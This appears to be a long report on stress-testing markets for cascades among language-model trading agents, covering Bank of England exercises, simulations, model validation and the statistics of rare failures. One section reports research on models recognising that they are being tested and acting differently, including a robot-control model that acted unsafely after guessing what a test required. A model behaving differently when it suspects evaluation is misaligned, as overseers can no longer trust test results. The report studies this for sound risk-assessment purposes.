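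The scenario was a geopolitical crisis that hits markets for ten business days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, so gilt prices fall sharply, and the extra yield that investors demand on company bonds rises by 1.3 points. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults. The Bank gave the firms a day-by-day account of these events and the paths of about 40 market prices and indicators.

In the first round, each firm worked out its losses from its actual positions on 31 October 2023 and reported what it would buy, sell, borrow or lend. The Bank's staff added up the answers and scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part. They also compared answers that ought to match, such as the loans that funds expected to receive and the loans that banks expected to make. In the second round, they told the firms that company bond prices had fallen further and that borrowing and hedging had become harder,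 and asked what each would do now. The firms were then reacting to the effects of one another's first-round responses, as A and B do in the second round of the example.

Some fund managers expected loans that banks would not have made. More than half of the managers counted on extra *repo*, short-term loans secured on bonds, to meet at least some urgent needs for cash. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent the extra money to. The banks had the money, but the hedge fund's default had made them wary of their clients. A fund that can't borrow as planned may have to sell bonds, and a test of that fund alone would miss this reaction if it accepted the fund's own plan.

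The worst trouble was in the market for sterling company bonds. Pension schemes had to find £16.5 billion for the leveraged funds they use to match their investments to future pensions. Many would have raised part of it by selling company bonds, following instructions agreed in advance and largely regardless of price. Insurers and banks were selling too. As market makers, banks were willing to buy only about £4 billion of these bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £3 billion of sell orders found no buyer.

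Even so, the Bank found no evidence that falling prices in this market would provoke significant further sales. In the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought at the lower prices, and unfilled sell orders shrank to about £2 billion. Most of the damage came from herding, as many firms sold at once in response to the same shock, and little of it came from a feedback loop.

The gilt market narrowly withstood the scenario. Sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to take on before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The result was out of date by the time the Bank published it in November 2024. Hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market at the start of the exercise, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut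 in repo lending to hedge funds, could now add as much as £5 billion of gilt sales, more than doubling the total.

The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report and covered one scenario in two rounds. Two rounds are enough when the gain is low, but with a gain of 0.9, the shock and the first two rounds of reaction make up only 27% of the eventual total, so a dangerous loop could look mild. The method also relies on firms knowing how they would behave. A fund manager can describe the fund's plans for a crisis, but may have little idea what its language-model agent would do. To find out, the firm would have to run the agent on the scenario many times and report the spread of its decisions.

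A second exercise covers private markets, where investment funds buy companies or lend to them outside the public exchanges. The Bank of England chose the subject partly because gaps in the data make the risks there difficult to assess. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) announced on 19 June that participants had received a scenario of a severe global recession lasting five years. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that there are 46 participants and that the scenario includes interest rates rising to 7%, a 35% fall in UK shares and various AI-related shocks. The final report is due in early 2027.

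The second exercise adds slower effects, such as lenders withdrawing support and companies then defaulting or cutting jobs. It will probably provide little evidence about trading agents, because it is about the financing of companies.

### Project Logos

A committee of the British parliament recommended stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed in April that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. She described scenario analysis that would feed into the Bank's existing tests, and simulation work with foreign counterparts on whether trading agents might herd.

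Project Logos, which the Bank launched two months later with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), fits that description. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build an agent-based model in which language-model agents manage investment portfolios. They will compare these agents' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions, to learn how language-model agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions strengthen or weaken the tendency to make the same decisions. According to the project's poster, they will also study amplification under stress and ways of influencing the agents' behaviour.

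The rule-based managers serve as a control group. If both kinds of manager sell together after the same news, the likely cause is the news or the constraints they share. If only the language-model agents sell together, the cause is more likely the models or their instructions, and a supervisor would have reason to ask for variety in those.

The project page, last updated in June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. The project concerns decisions about what to hold in a portfolio, so even a reassuring result would not cover agents that make payments, move deposits or trade within fractions of a second.

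### A model of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a future in which agents manage the savings of millions of clients. The model contains 20 shares, cash and a few thousand agents, each standing for many clients. An agent forms a view of each share and updates the portfolio whenever its client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large market moves. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when measured volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them when the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents' combined orders then move prices.

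Kohli, an independent researcher, took many of the settings from data. The underlying share returns come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days to roughly preserve the shape of crashes. The largest provider of AI models serves 80.5% of the agents, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The similarity between different providers' models comes from an experiment with real language models. Nobody knows how much of the market such agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%, with 5% as the standard case.

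#### The theorems

The first theorem gives the number of independent investors whose combined views would swing as much as those of all the agents together. With a very large number of agents, it is

N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the fraction of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, and c is the fraction of the remaining variation that is common to all providers' models. H measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. With h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, N is about 2.0, so the views of millions of clients' agents would behave like those of two people. Even if every provider had only a tiny market share, making H close to 0, N would be only 3.5, because different providers' models resemble one another.

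The second theorem concerns selling. When a sale always moves the price in proportion to its size, the total effect is shock/(1 − g), as in a simple feedback loop. The gain g is the product of the agents' share of the market, the fraction of them that run the same selling rule, the amount each sells per unit of price fall, and the effect of a sale on the price. The gain therefore grows in proportion to the agents' market share, so if it is 0.2 when they manage 5% of the market, it reaches 1 when they manage 25%.

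In the full simulation, however, the effect of a sale on the price grows only with the square root of the sale's size, so four times as much selling moves the price twice as far. Studies of large orders support this rule. The rule also makes a cascade weaken as it grows, and Kohli found no runaway cascade at any market share between 1% and 15%.

#### What made extreme falls worse

Kohli's main measure is the fall in the share index, caused by the agents themselves, that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days. Yearly volatility was 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market and 19.5% with none, so a supervisor who watched only volatility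 would have missed the danger.

The concentration of providers did not make these falls worse. An agent with a strong view usually sells one stock to buy another, which leaves the market as a whole roughly unchanged. The risk checks, by contrast, make agents sell everything, and at about the same time, because all the agents measure volatility in the same way. Concentration mattered when something went wrong at a single provider. A five-day burst of false bad news that reached only the largest provider's agents lowered the index by about 1%, compared with 0.2% when ten providers had equal shares.

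Kohli also added the agents to records of real crises. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the low 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early in a long decline and began buying back before it ended. A supervisor who tested the agents only against 2008 could have concluded that they steady the market.

The remedies that worked were the ones that acted on the automatic selling:

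| Remedy | Change in the extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers of AI models | No measurable change |
| More personalised advice | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five or ten days | 24% or 36% smaller |
| Risk rules that differ between agents | 43% to 52% smaller |
| A daily cap on agents' trading once it passes a threshold | 27% to 59% smaller |
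| Five-day trades, varied rules and a cap together | 63% smaller |

The tightest cap restricted trading on 54% of days, which few markets would accept. In the combination, the cap took effect on fewer than 1% of days, and the cost to clients was too small to measure. Kohli repeated the combined test under 14 different assumptions, and the combination reduced the extreme falls by 59% to 70% every time.

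Another theorem predicted that slower trading would mainly help against rules triggered by volatility and do little against rules triggered by losses. In the full simulation, however, slower trading reduced the extreme falls by 19% when every agent used a volatility rule and by 34% when every agent used a loss rule. The theorem covers only the volatility that the agents create by their own selling, but most of the volatility in the simulation came from outside events, which slower selling cannot change. The proof is correct, but a supervisor who relied on it would have chosen the wrong remedy for this market.

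#### The fragility index

A supervisor cannot see each agent's rules, so Kohli proposed an index based on totals:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − g)

In this formula, s is the typical size of the agents' combined net trading in a day, as a fraction of the market's volume, σ is the market's daily volatility, and Y measures how strongly trades move prices. The gain g is estimated from data on how much the agents sell after a fall and how much the price falls when they sell. Firms could add up their clients' trades in encrypted form, so that the supervisor would learn only the total.

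To test the index, Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with random settings. He calculated the index from the first two and a half years of each and used it to predict the extreme falls in the second half. In the 80 economies he had set aside for checking, the index explained 56% of the variation. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none of it.

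Leaving the gain out of the formula did not change the result, because the gain was small in nearly all of these economies. The gain would matter most when it is close to 1, where there is a risk of a cascade. The test therefore supports the index as a measure of ordinary fragility, but it provides little evidence about whether the index would warn a supervisor of a runaway loop.

Kohli lists further limits. The translation from the index to a percentage fall depends on the model's rule for price impact and on the range of economies simulated, and it should be re-estimated once data on real agents exist. The figure for Y is also uncertain. The index covers selling across the whole market, so crowding into or out of individual shares would need separate statistics. The model's agents also follow fixed rules, and no traders try to profit from predicting their behaviour. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's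 experiments suggest that real agents might learn to do that.

### What a run without a cascade covers

A simulation that ends without a cascade shows that the loop died out for one combination of rules, shock and settings. How much a thousand such runs should reassure a supervisor depends on how many other combinations are possible and how the modeller chose which ones to run.

Kohli varied 16 settings across the 240 economies, including the agents' share of the market, the number of providers and the speed of trading. Testing two values for each setting would require 65,536 combinations, and testing five would require about 153 billion. A run takes about eight seconds on one processor core, so running all 153 billion would take roughly 39,000 years on that core. Testing each combination with 20 different shocks would take 20 times as long.

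Testing a random sample of combinations can still limit how common the dangerous ones are likely to be. If 1% of combinations lead to a cascade, the chance that 240 random draws miss all of them is about 9%. If 0.1% do, the chance is about 79%. So 240 draws without a cascade are good evidence that dangerous combinations do not make up much more than 1% of the range sampled, however many settings there are.

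But a dangerous combination that is fairly likely in a crisis can be very rare in the sample. Suppose a cascade requires six of the settings to be in the worst fifth of their range at the same time. If the modeller draws each setting independently, this happens on average once in 15,625 draws, and 240 draws have a 1.5% chance of including it. In a real panic the six may well move together, as volatility rises, buyers withdraw, and worried clients all open their apps at once.

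A deliberate search for the worst case does much better, because each run guides the next. The modeller tries five values of one setting, keeps the one that produces the largest loss, and moves on to the next setting. If each of the six makes losses larger regardless of the other settings, 80 runs will find the dangerous combination, in about 11 minutes. The method fails if two settings are harmful only in combination, since changing either one alone doesn't increase losses. Testing every pair of settings, with five values for each setting, takes 3,000 runs, or just under seven hours. Both searches take longer in practice because chance affects the largest losses, so the modeller has to repeat each run several times.

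Central banks already have software that searches a model's settings automatically. Borsos and colleagues describe tools that do this by, for example, fitting a quick statistical approximation to the runs completed so far, or repeatedly combining the most successful settings. Researchers built these tools to find the settings that best match real data, but the same tools could search for the settings that produce the largest loss. Researchers could test whether such a search finds cascades by planting a combination of settings known to cause one.

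A search cannot find a danger that depends on something the modeller has held fixed. In one check on the combined remedy, Kohli represented buyers withdrawing from turbulent markets by letting sales move prices up to twice as far as usual, and the simulated economies remained stable. When he raised the maximum to three times, one of the three economies without the remedy collapsed, with price falls that grew without limit, while all three with the remedy survived. This maximum was not among the 16 settings that varied in the 240 economies, so drawing more economies in the same way would not have revealed the collapse.

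That result may be more useful to a supervisor than the hundreds of stable runs, because it shows roughly where the danger begins. An exchange could add a condition to its claim, that no sale moves prices more than twice as far as usual, and measure this daily from its own trading records. It would still need a plan for when the condition failed, probably during a panic. The true threshold might also not lie between two and three times the usual price movement, because real markets may not behave like the model.

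## Whether a simulation can be trusted about events that have not happened

Kohli found conditions under which a simulated market collapsed, but no real market yet has enough AI wealth managers for anyone to check whether it would collapse under the same conditions. Any simulation of a cascade among AI agents has the same problem, because there are no data on real cascades of this kind.

Modellers use *verification* to check that a program does what its author meant, and *validation* to check that the model matches the world. A fire-sale program that lowers the price by 10% where its author meant 1% fails verification, and working through two rounds by hand will expose the mistake. If the program applies the 1% correctly but real bond prices would fall by 3%, it fails validation, and checking the code will not reveal the error.

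Verification is the easier of the two, but modellers have often neglected it. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report that researchers who tried to replicate earlier agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some of the field's findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) had milder trouble rebuilding a published model of fast and slow traders. The original paper did not describe in detail how to start the simulation. With the suggested settings, the slow traders typically placed orders for less than one unit, which real markets don't allow, and most of the fast traders' orders came out as zero. Platt and Gebbie had to replace the rule for order sizes.

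### Regularities, parameters and forecasts

The usual first test of validity is whether simulated prices show the same statistical regularities as real ones. One is *fat tails*, meaning that very large price changes are much more common than the bell curve implies. If a share index typically moved by 1% a day and followed the bell curve, it would fall by at least 5% in a day about once in 14,000 years, yet real indices have had many such days in the past century. Another is *clustered volatility*, the tendency of turbulent days to follow turbulent days. According to *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019), studies that introduce large models seldom go beyond this test, and researchers typically adjust the settings by hand until the regularities appear.

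Simulations with very different mechanisms can pass the same test of realism. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) lists traders who place orders almost at random, traders who switch between strategies, and fully rational traders in a market with suitably chosen random noise. In the last kind of market, large falls may come from large outside shocks, without any feedback among the traders, and slowing the agents' selling would then achieve little.

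A stricter test is to estimate the model's settings from data. The modeller picks some statistics, such as the average volatility and the fatness of the tails, and a search program changes the settings until the simulated statistics match the real ones. A close match would be reassuring if only one combination of settings could produce it. Platt and Gebbie tried this with their rebuilt model and the trading records of one share in Johannesburg, and the data did not determine the settings. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) describes this as usual, and counts its own calibration as reasonably successful although only four of eight simulated statistics agreed with the real ones within the margins of error. Researchers often vary a setting, such as the number of fast traders, to learn how it affects a market. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*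 (2016) points out that this is questionable when the setting is only weakly linked to real data.

The most demanding of the usual tests is to fit the model to some years of data and compare its predictions with data from other years that the modeller held back. This guards against a model that only reproduces the data it was fitted to, but the held-back years rarely contain a cascade.

### Two models that agree in calm markets

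Suppose that in a plain model every 1% fall in price leads to a further 0.4% fall through ordinary selling, a feedback gain of 0.4. A forced-sale model has the same ordinary selling, but once the price has fallen by 5% in total, lenders begin to make borrowers sell. Each 1% beyond that point then causes an extra 0.5% fall, so the gain rises to 0.9. For a shock s large enough to pass the 5% mark, the total fall T satisfies

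T = s + 0.4T + 0.5(T − 5), which gives T = 10s − 25

| Outside shock | Total fall, plain model | Total fall, forced-sale model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 6% | 10% | 35% |

If no shock in ten years of data exceeded 3%, the two models produce identical prices on every day of the record, so their volatility, tails and all other price statistics are identical too. Fitting either model to the data gives a gain of 0.4. The 0.5 figure for forced sales never affected a price, so nobody can estimate it from prices. Held-back data can distinguish the models only if they contain a shock above 3%. If such shocks arrive at random about once in ten years, a two-year held-back period has an 18% chance of including one.

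More price data from calm years would not distinguish between the models, but the lenders' contracts might, because they set out when a lender can force a sale. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* recommends checking the behaviour of individual participants as well as the overall statistics, since fewer mechanisms can match both, though more than one still might. Research at the US Office of Financial Research, included in a survey by Borsos and colleagues, similarly found that stability measures built from detailed trading data gave the best warning of flash crashes. Usually only regulators and exchanges have this data.

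### When people learn the rule

Even a model with the right mechanism can fail once someone acts on its results. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people's decisions depend on the policies in force, so a new policy changes the behaviour measured under the old one. *ADAGE* (2025) applies this objection, known as the *Lucas critique*, to agent-based models whose participants follow fixed rules. For example, the Bank of England found in a simulation that spreading investors' withdrawals over a longer period softens a shock, but the simulated investors do not respond to the rule itself. Real investors who know they will have to wait for their money may ask for it at the first sign of trouble, so the rule could bring withdrawals forward.

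Measures of risk can have a similar problem. Banks commonly use *value-at-risk*, an estimate of the loss they will exceed on only, say, 1% of days. Danielsson (2002), in *The emperor has no clothes*, argued that market data depend on how participants behave, so statistics from stable times are a poor guide to crises, and that using value-at-risk in regulation can increase risk. For example, a rise in measured risk could oblige many banks to sell at once, which would make prices more volatile and raise the measure again.

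The critique is weaker when a change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, and that old behaviour remains a fair guide until then. That argument is about people and interest rates, but a language-model agent that reads regulatory announcements could take a new rule into account the day it appears.

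A partial answer is to let the simulated agents relearn their behaviour after each rule change. *ADAGE* does this with two layers, one for the agents and one for the rules, and each adapts to the other. The modeller no longer assumes that behaviour stays fixed, but still has to show that the simulated agents learn as the real ones would.

### Language models as stand-ins

A supervisor who simulates a market of AI agents will rarely have the firms' own systems, which combine a language model with private instructions, data and trading limits. The easy substitute is a publicly available model with instructions the researchers wrote. Central banks will face this problem in Project Logos unless firms supply their agents.

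Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether such instructions produce the intended behaviour. They simulated 32 agents trading five US shares over the 253 trading days of 2024, using each of four language models. Every ten days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. Half the agents had instructions describing a tendency to follow the majority, and the other half had neutral ones. The researchers assigned three other traits, including loss aversion, in the same way. Agents with the loss-aversion instructions behaved measurably differently from the rest in all four models, but the herding instructions had a statistically significant effect only in Qwen.

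Even that one result is shaky. Excluding loss aversion, the study made 12 comparisons and found two significant effects with a p-value of 0.04, when chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 significant effects. With 16 agents on each side, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. But a modeller who writes "you tend to follow the crowd" still can't assume that the agent will, and a simulation built on that assumption could understate herding.

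Instructions can also influence agents too strongly. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) reports a pilot test in which extreme descriptions of an agent's personality routinely overrode the market signals and led to irrational trades. The paper proposes using the language model only to interpret the news and letting a numerical rule decide the trades. This makes the simulation easier to control, but less like a firm whose language model makes the decisions.

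A simulation also has to predict when investors will trade, not just how much. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) compared language models' predictions with what real investors did on 1,239 days of individual activity, 307 of which included a trade. No model reliably beat a simple behavioural rule. GPT-5.6-Luna predicted roughly the right number of trades but put many of them on the wrong dates. Such errors are crucial when predicting a cascade, because a hundred investors who each sell once a year are harmless unless they sell on the same afternoon.

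*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that a minor change in one conversation between agents can tip the behaviour of the whole network, so a second run of a simulation may end quite differently. Running the simulation many times would show how often this happens. However, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 social simulations built on language models and found that most relied on a single run and none adequately tested how the results depended on the settings. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as judging whether the agents seemed believable. But an agent can write a believable investment memo and still react to a falling price very differently from the system it represents.

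### Crises the model has already read about

A trading agent's language model was probably trained on accounts of the 2008 and 2020 crises, so replaying them may not show how the agent would act in a crisis that has not happened yet. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall exact stock index levels and unemployment rates from before October 2023, when its training data end. They told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in later quarters would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98.0% of the time. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, though this figure is rough because it covers only about eight quarters.

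Hiding names and dates does not solve the problem. The researchers took a transcript of managers at Ethan Allen, a furniture company, discussing its results, and removed the company's name, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every disguised transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

An agent replayed through 2008 might therefore sell in August because its model has memorised what happened in September. Its owner would see an early, orderly exit, but the agent would have no such memory in a new crisis. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen the outcome, skill and memory cannot be told apart from its answers alone.

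A model's memory of past outcomes can have a large effect on its results in tests on past data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a way to weaken this memory while the model makes decisions. It cut the average return in these tests by 67.1% for the most affected of five models. For the three larger models, returns hardly changed in 2025, which the researchers treated as outside the training data, so the method probably removed memory more than skill.

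*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a simpler screen: asking the model what it recalls about a company on a given date before using that date in a test. An accurate answer is a reason to discard the date, but a poor one doesn't show that the date is safe to use, because the model might recall more if the question were worded differently. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading. Of the 16 to which the question of model memory applied, 11 reported nothing about it and none documented it fully. The cleanest test uses events from after the training data end, but for a recent model that leaves only a few months of history, which will rarely include a crisis.

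### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may also behave differently when something in its inputs suggests it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read test questions and messages from real users. Given one of each, a simple statistical probe of that activity could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet under a deliberately cautious scoring rule, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, so reading an agent's written reasoning is a poor way to find out whether it suspects one.

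The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated suspicion had little effect on models' behaviour, and by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it made one model refuse more requests. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

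None of this work involved trading. The closest comparison is perhaps *SayDo* (2026), in which language models controlled simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39% if suspicion arose in a fifth of the episodes, a small error, but 24% if it arose in all of them. However, the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be the easiest to refuse, so suspicion may not be the cause. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer to a test, but then guessed that the test required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

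*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". A firm whose agents already trade can reduce it by giving a simulated agent the exact inputs the live agent received on a past day and comparing their decisions. If the decisions differ more than those from two runs of the same agent normally do, the simulation is missing something. If they agree, the simulation is right about that sort of day.

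### Updates that change many agents at once

Like laboratory tests, a simulation's validation goes out of date when a supplier releases a new version of the model that the agents run on. Suppose ten firms' agents each contribute 0.05 to a market's feedback gain, for a total of 0.5. If four of the firms rent the same model and an update doubles their agents' contributions, the total rises to 0.7, and a shock that used to double now grows to 3.3 times its size. If the ten firms each changed their own programs at different times, the total would be less likely to move that far in one night, because some changes would offset others.

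Xu and colleagues conclude that each new version of a model needs a fresh check of what it has memorised. A firm can delay retesting by asking its supplier for a version that stays unchanged, but only until the supplier withdraws it.

### What an imperfect model can still do

Larooij and Törnberg adopt a standard from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent called *operational validity*, which means that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations where people will use it. This is more sensible than requiring a model to be right about everything, because these objections would then rule out every model. A model can be accurate enough to help choose a remedy even if it cannot forecast the size of a crash.

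The plain and forced-sale models show when that works. After a 6% shock, they give these total falls:

| Remedy | Plain model | Forced-sale model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| Halve ordinary selling | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Prevent forced sales | 10% | 10% |
| Halve both kinds of selling | 7.5% | 8.6% |

Halving both kinds of selling works at least as well as any other remedy in both models, so a supervisor can choose it without knowing which model is right. The choice between halving ordinary selling and preventing forced sales depends on the model, and a supervisor cannot settle it with data from calm periods. A ranking of remedies is therefore trustworthy only if it holds in every model that fits the evidence.

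Some agent-based models have also forecast well. Borsos and colleagues report that Hommes and Poledna's model of the euro area generally predicted held-back data significantly better than standard models across the financial crisis of 2007–08, the sovereign debt crisis and the COVID-19 recession. But Hommes and Poledna built the model after all three, so they knew what sort of events it had to handle, and it forecasts the wider economy, which moves much more slowly than a market in a flash crash.

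A modeller can check a simulation against small experiments before a crisis comes. *Machine Spirits* (2026) puts six language-model agents in the place of the human participants in a laboratory asset market, where the participants make their forecasts each round before the price is calculated. A supervisor could run a firm's actual agents in a market of this size and see whether the large simulation predicts what they do. A firm can run its own agents as often as it likes, which makes such a simulation easier to check than older models of panic, since nobody can put thousands of frightened depositors in a laboratory.

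In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated depositors with a language model and checked their choices against a small laboratory experiment on bank runs. The full simulation reproduced the order in which banks failed in the US crisis of 2023, which began with Silicon Valley Bank. That match is weaker evidence if the model's training data included accounts of the crisis. Their results on how failures spread are more useful. Failures rose sharply once the rate at which alarm spilled over from one bank's depositors to another's passed about 0.10, and links between depositors that were weak on their own had a powerful combined effect. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and "not a calibrated forecast".

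*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) goes further and argues that policymakers should use such simulations to explore what could happen rather than to predict what will, because there is no way to establish whether the predictions can be trusted. Exploration can tell a supervisor which conditions to monitor. But a firm that offers its simulation as evidence that its agents are safe is making a prediction, and exploration is not enough to support one.

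### What a firm should hand over

A firm that makes such a prediction should file it with the supervisor before the outcome is known. The firm doesn't need to wait for a crisis to test its predictions. It could state how much its agents will sell after each 1% fall in price over the coming quarter, and give a range that it expects to be right 90% of the time. If only 70 of 100 results lie within their ranges, the firm understands its agents less well than it thought. If about 90 do, the supervisor has good evidence about how the agents respond to small falls, but not about how they would respond to a 6% shock.

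For large shocks, a firm that cannot tell whether the plain or the forced-sale model is right should report a fall of 10% to 35%, because a single figure would hide its uncertainty. The supervisor can then ask for the data, such as lending contracts, that would narrow the range most.

The firm should also disclose every version of the agent it tried. Suppose it tests ten versions, each of which causes a cascade in one run out of five, and runs each version ten times. There is a 68% chance that at least one version will show no cascade, and the firm may honestly believe it has found a safe one. Xu and colleagues describe a milder case in FinMem, a trading system whose developers chose its risk setting based on the returns it earned in the test itself. They point out that repeating the trial five times does not correct for this. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on scenarios that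 were not used to choose it, preferably ones the supervisor has kept back. Xu and colleagues also ask for the exact model version, the date its training data end, and the spread of results over at least three complete runs, though three runs are far too few to catch a rare cascade.

The firm should also report which conditions caused a cascade in the simulation and how severe they had to be. To find out, it should keep making conditions worse until a cascade occurs, by withdrawing buyers, raising the agents' market share or giving every agent the same instructions.

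Finally, someone outside the firm should rebuild the simulation from a written description, without using the firm's code. If the two versions disagree, either the description is incomplete or one of the programs has a mistake. The outsider should then repeat the runs with a different language model in the agents that stand in for other firms. The firm does not know which models its competitors use, so a result that depends on the choice of model is weak evidence about the real market.

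## What years without a cascade prove

If a firm's simulation fails to convince a supervisor, the firm may point instead to its record, such as six years of its agents trading without a cascade. This evidence comes from real markets, so it doesn't depend on whether simulated agents resemble real ones. It bears on claims about how often cascades occur, and a short calculation shows how far it supports them.

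### The rule of three

Suppose cascades arrive at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT). If the true rate is one every ten years, six quiet years have a 55% chance of happening anyway. To find the highest rate that a quiet record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which so quiet a record would have only a 5% chance:

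e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the rate of cascades after six quiet years is 3/6 a year, or one every two years. To support "less than once a century", the limit must fall to 0.01 a year, which takes about 300 quiet years. If one cascade happens during the period, about 474 years in total are needed.

The 95% confidence attached to this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of going this long without a cascade would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. By Bayes' rule, that probability also depends on what the supervisor had reason to believe before seeing the record.

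Watching fifty markets for six years supplies 300 market-years of evidence, but the value of that evidence depends on whether one cascade can strike all the markets together. Let i be the yearly rate of cascades that start in one market and stay there, and c the rate of those that strike all fifty. The chance of seeing neither kind in six years is e^(−6(c + 50i)), so a record without cascades limits only the sum c + 50i, to at most 0.5. If the markets are independent, c is zero and i is at most 0.01, which is the once-a-century claim. But if the danger lies in a model that agents in all fifty markets share, c could be as high as 0.5, and watching fifty markets gives the supervisor no more information than watching one. Even if the markets are independent, fifty markets that each have a cascade once a century will produce one somewhere every two years on average.

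### What engineers learned from testing software

Aircraft engineers faced this difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software at that limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testers should expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how six experimental programs improved as bugs were removed, and found that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

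One cascade a century, or about one in 900,000 hours, is a far easier target. But an aircraft maker can run many copies of its software at the same time, while there is only one market in UK government bonds, and only a simulation can run it faster than real time.

Some engineers hoped to get around this problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would still have a 92% chance of showing none, and the testers might well conclude that the versions fail independently. If they did, the system would fail hundreds of times more often than they expected.

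Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Trading agents from different suppliers may likewise misjudge the same unusual market conditions, so variety among suppliers reduces c but does not eliminate it.

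Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a failure-free period promises about the next one. They began with an observer who has no idea what the failure rate is and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ years without a failure, the observer gives more weight to low rates, and averaging over all of them gives

probability of a further t years without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after six quiet years there is an even chance of another six, and about a 6% chance of another hundred. An observer who starts with more confidence in the system will be more optimistic, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In one of their examples, someone who tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median life of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

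### Adding other grounds for confidence

Supervisors usually know something beforehand, such as how carefully a firm checked its agents or what limits it built into them. Bayes' rule requires turning this knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor only has to state one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

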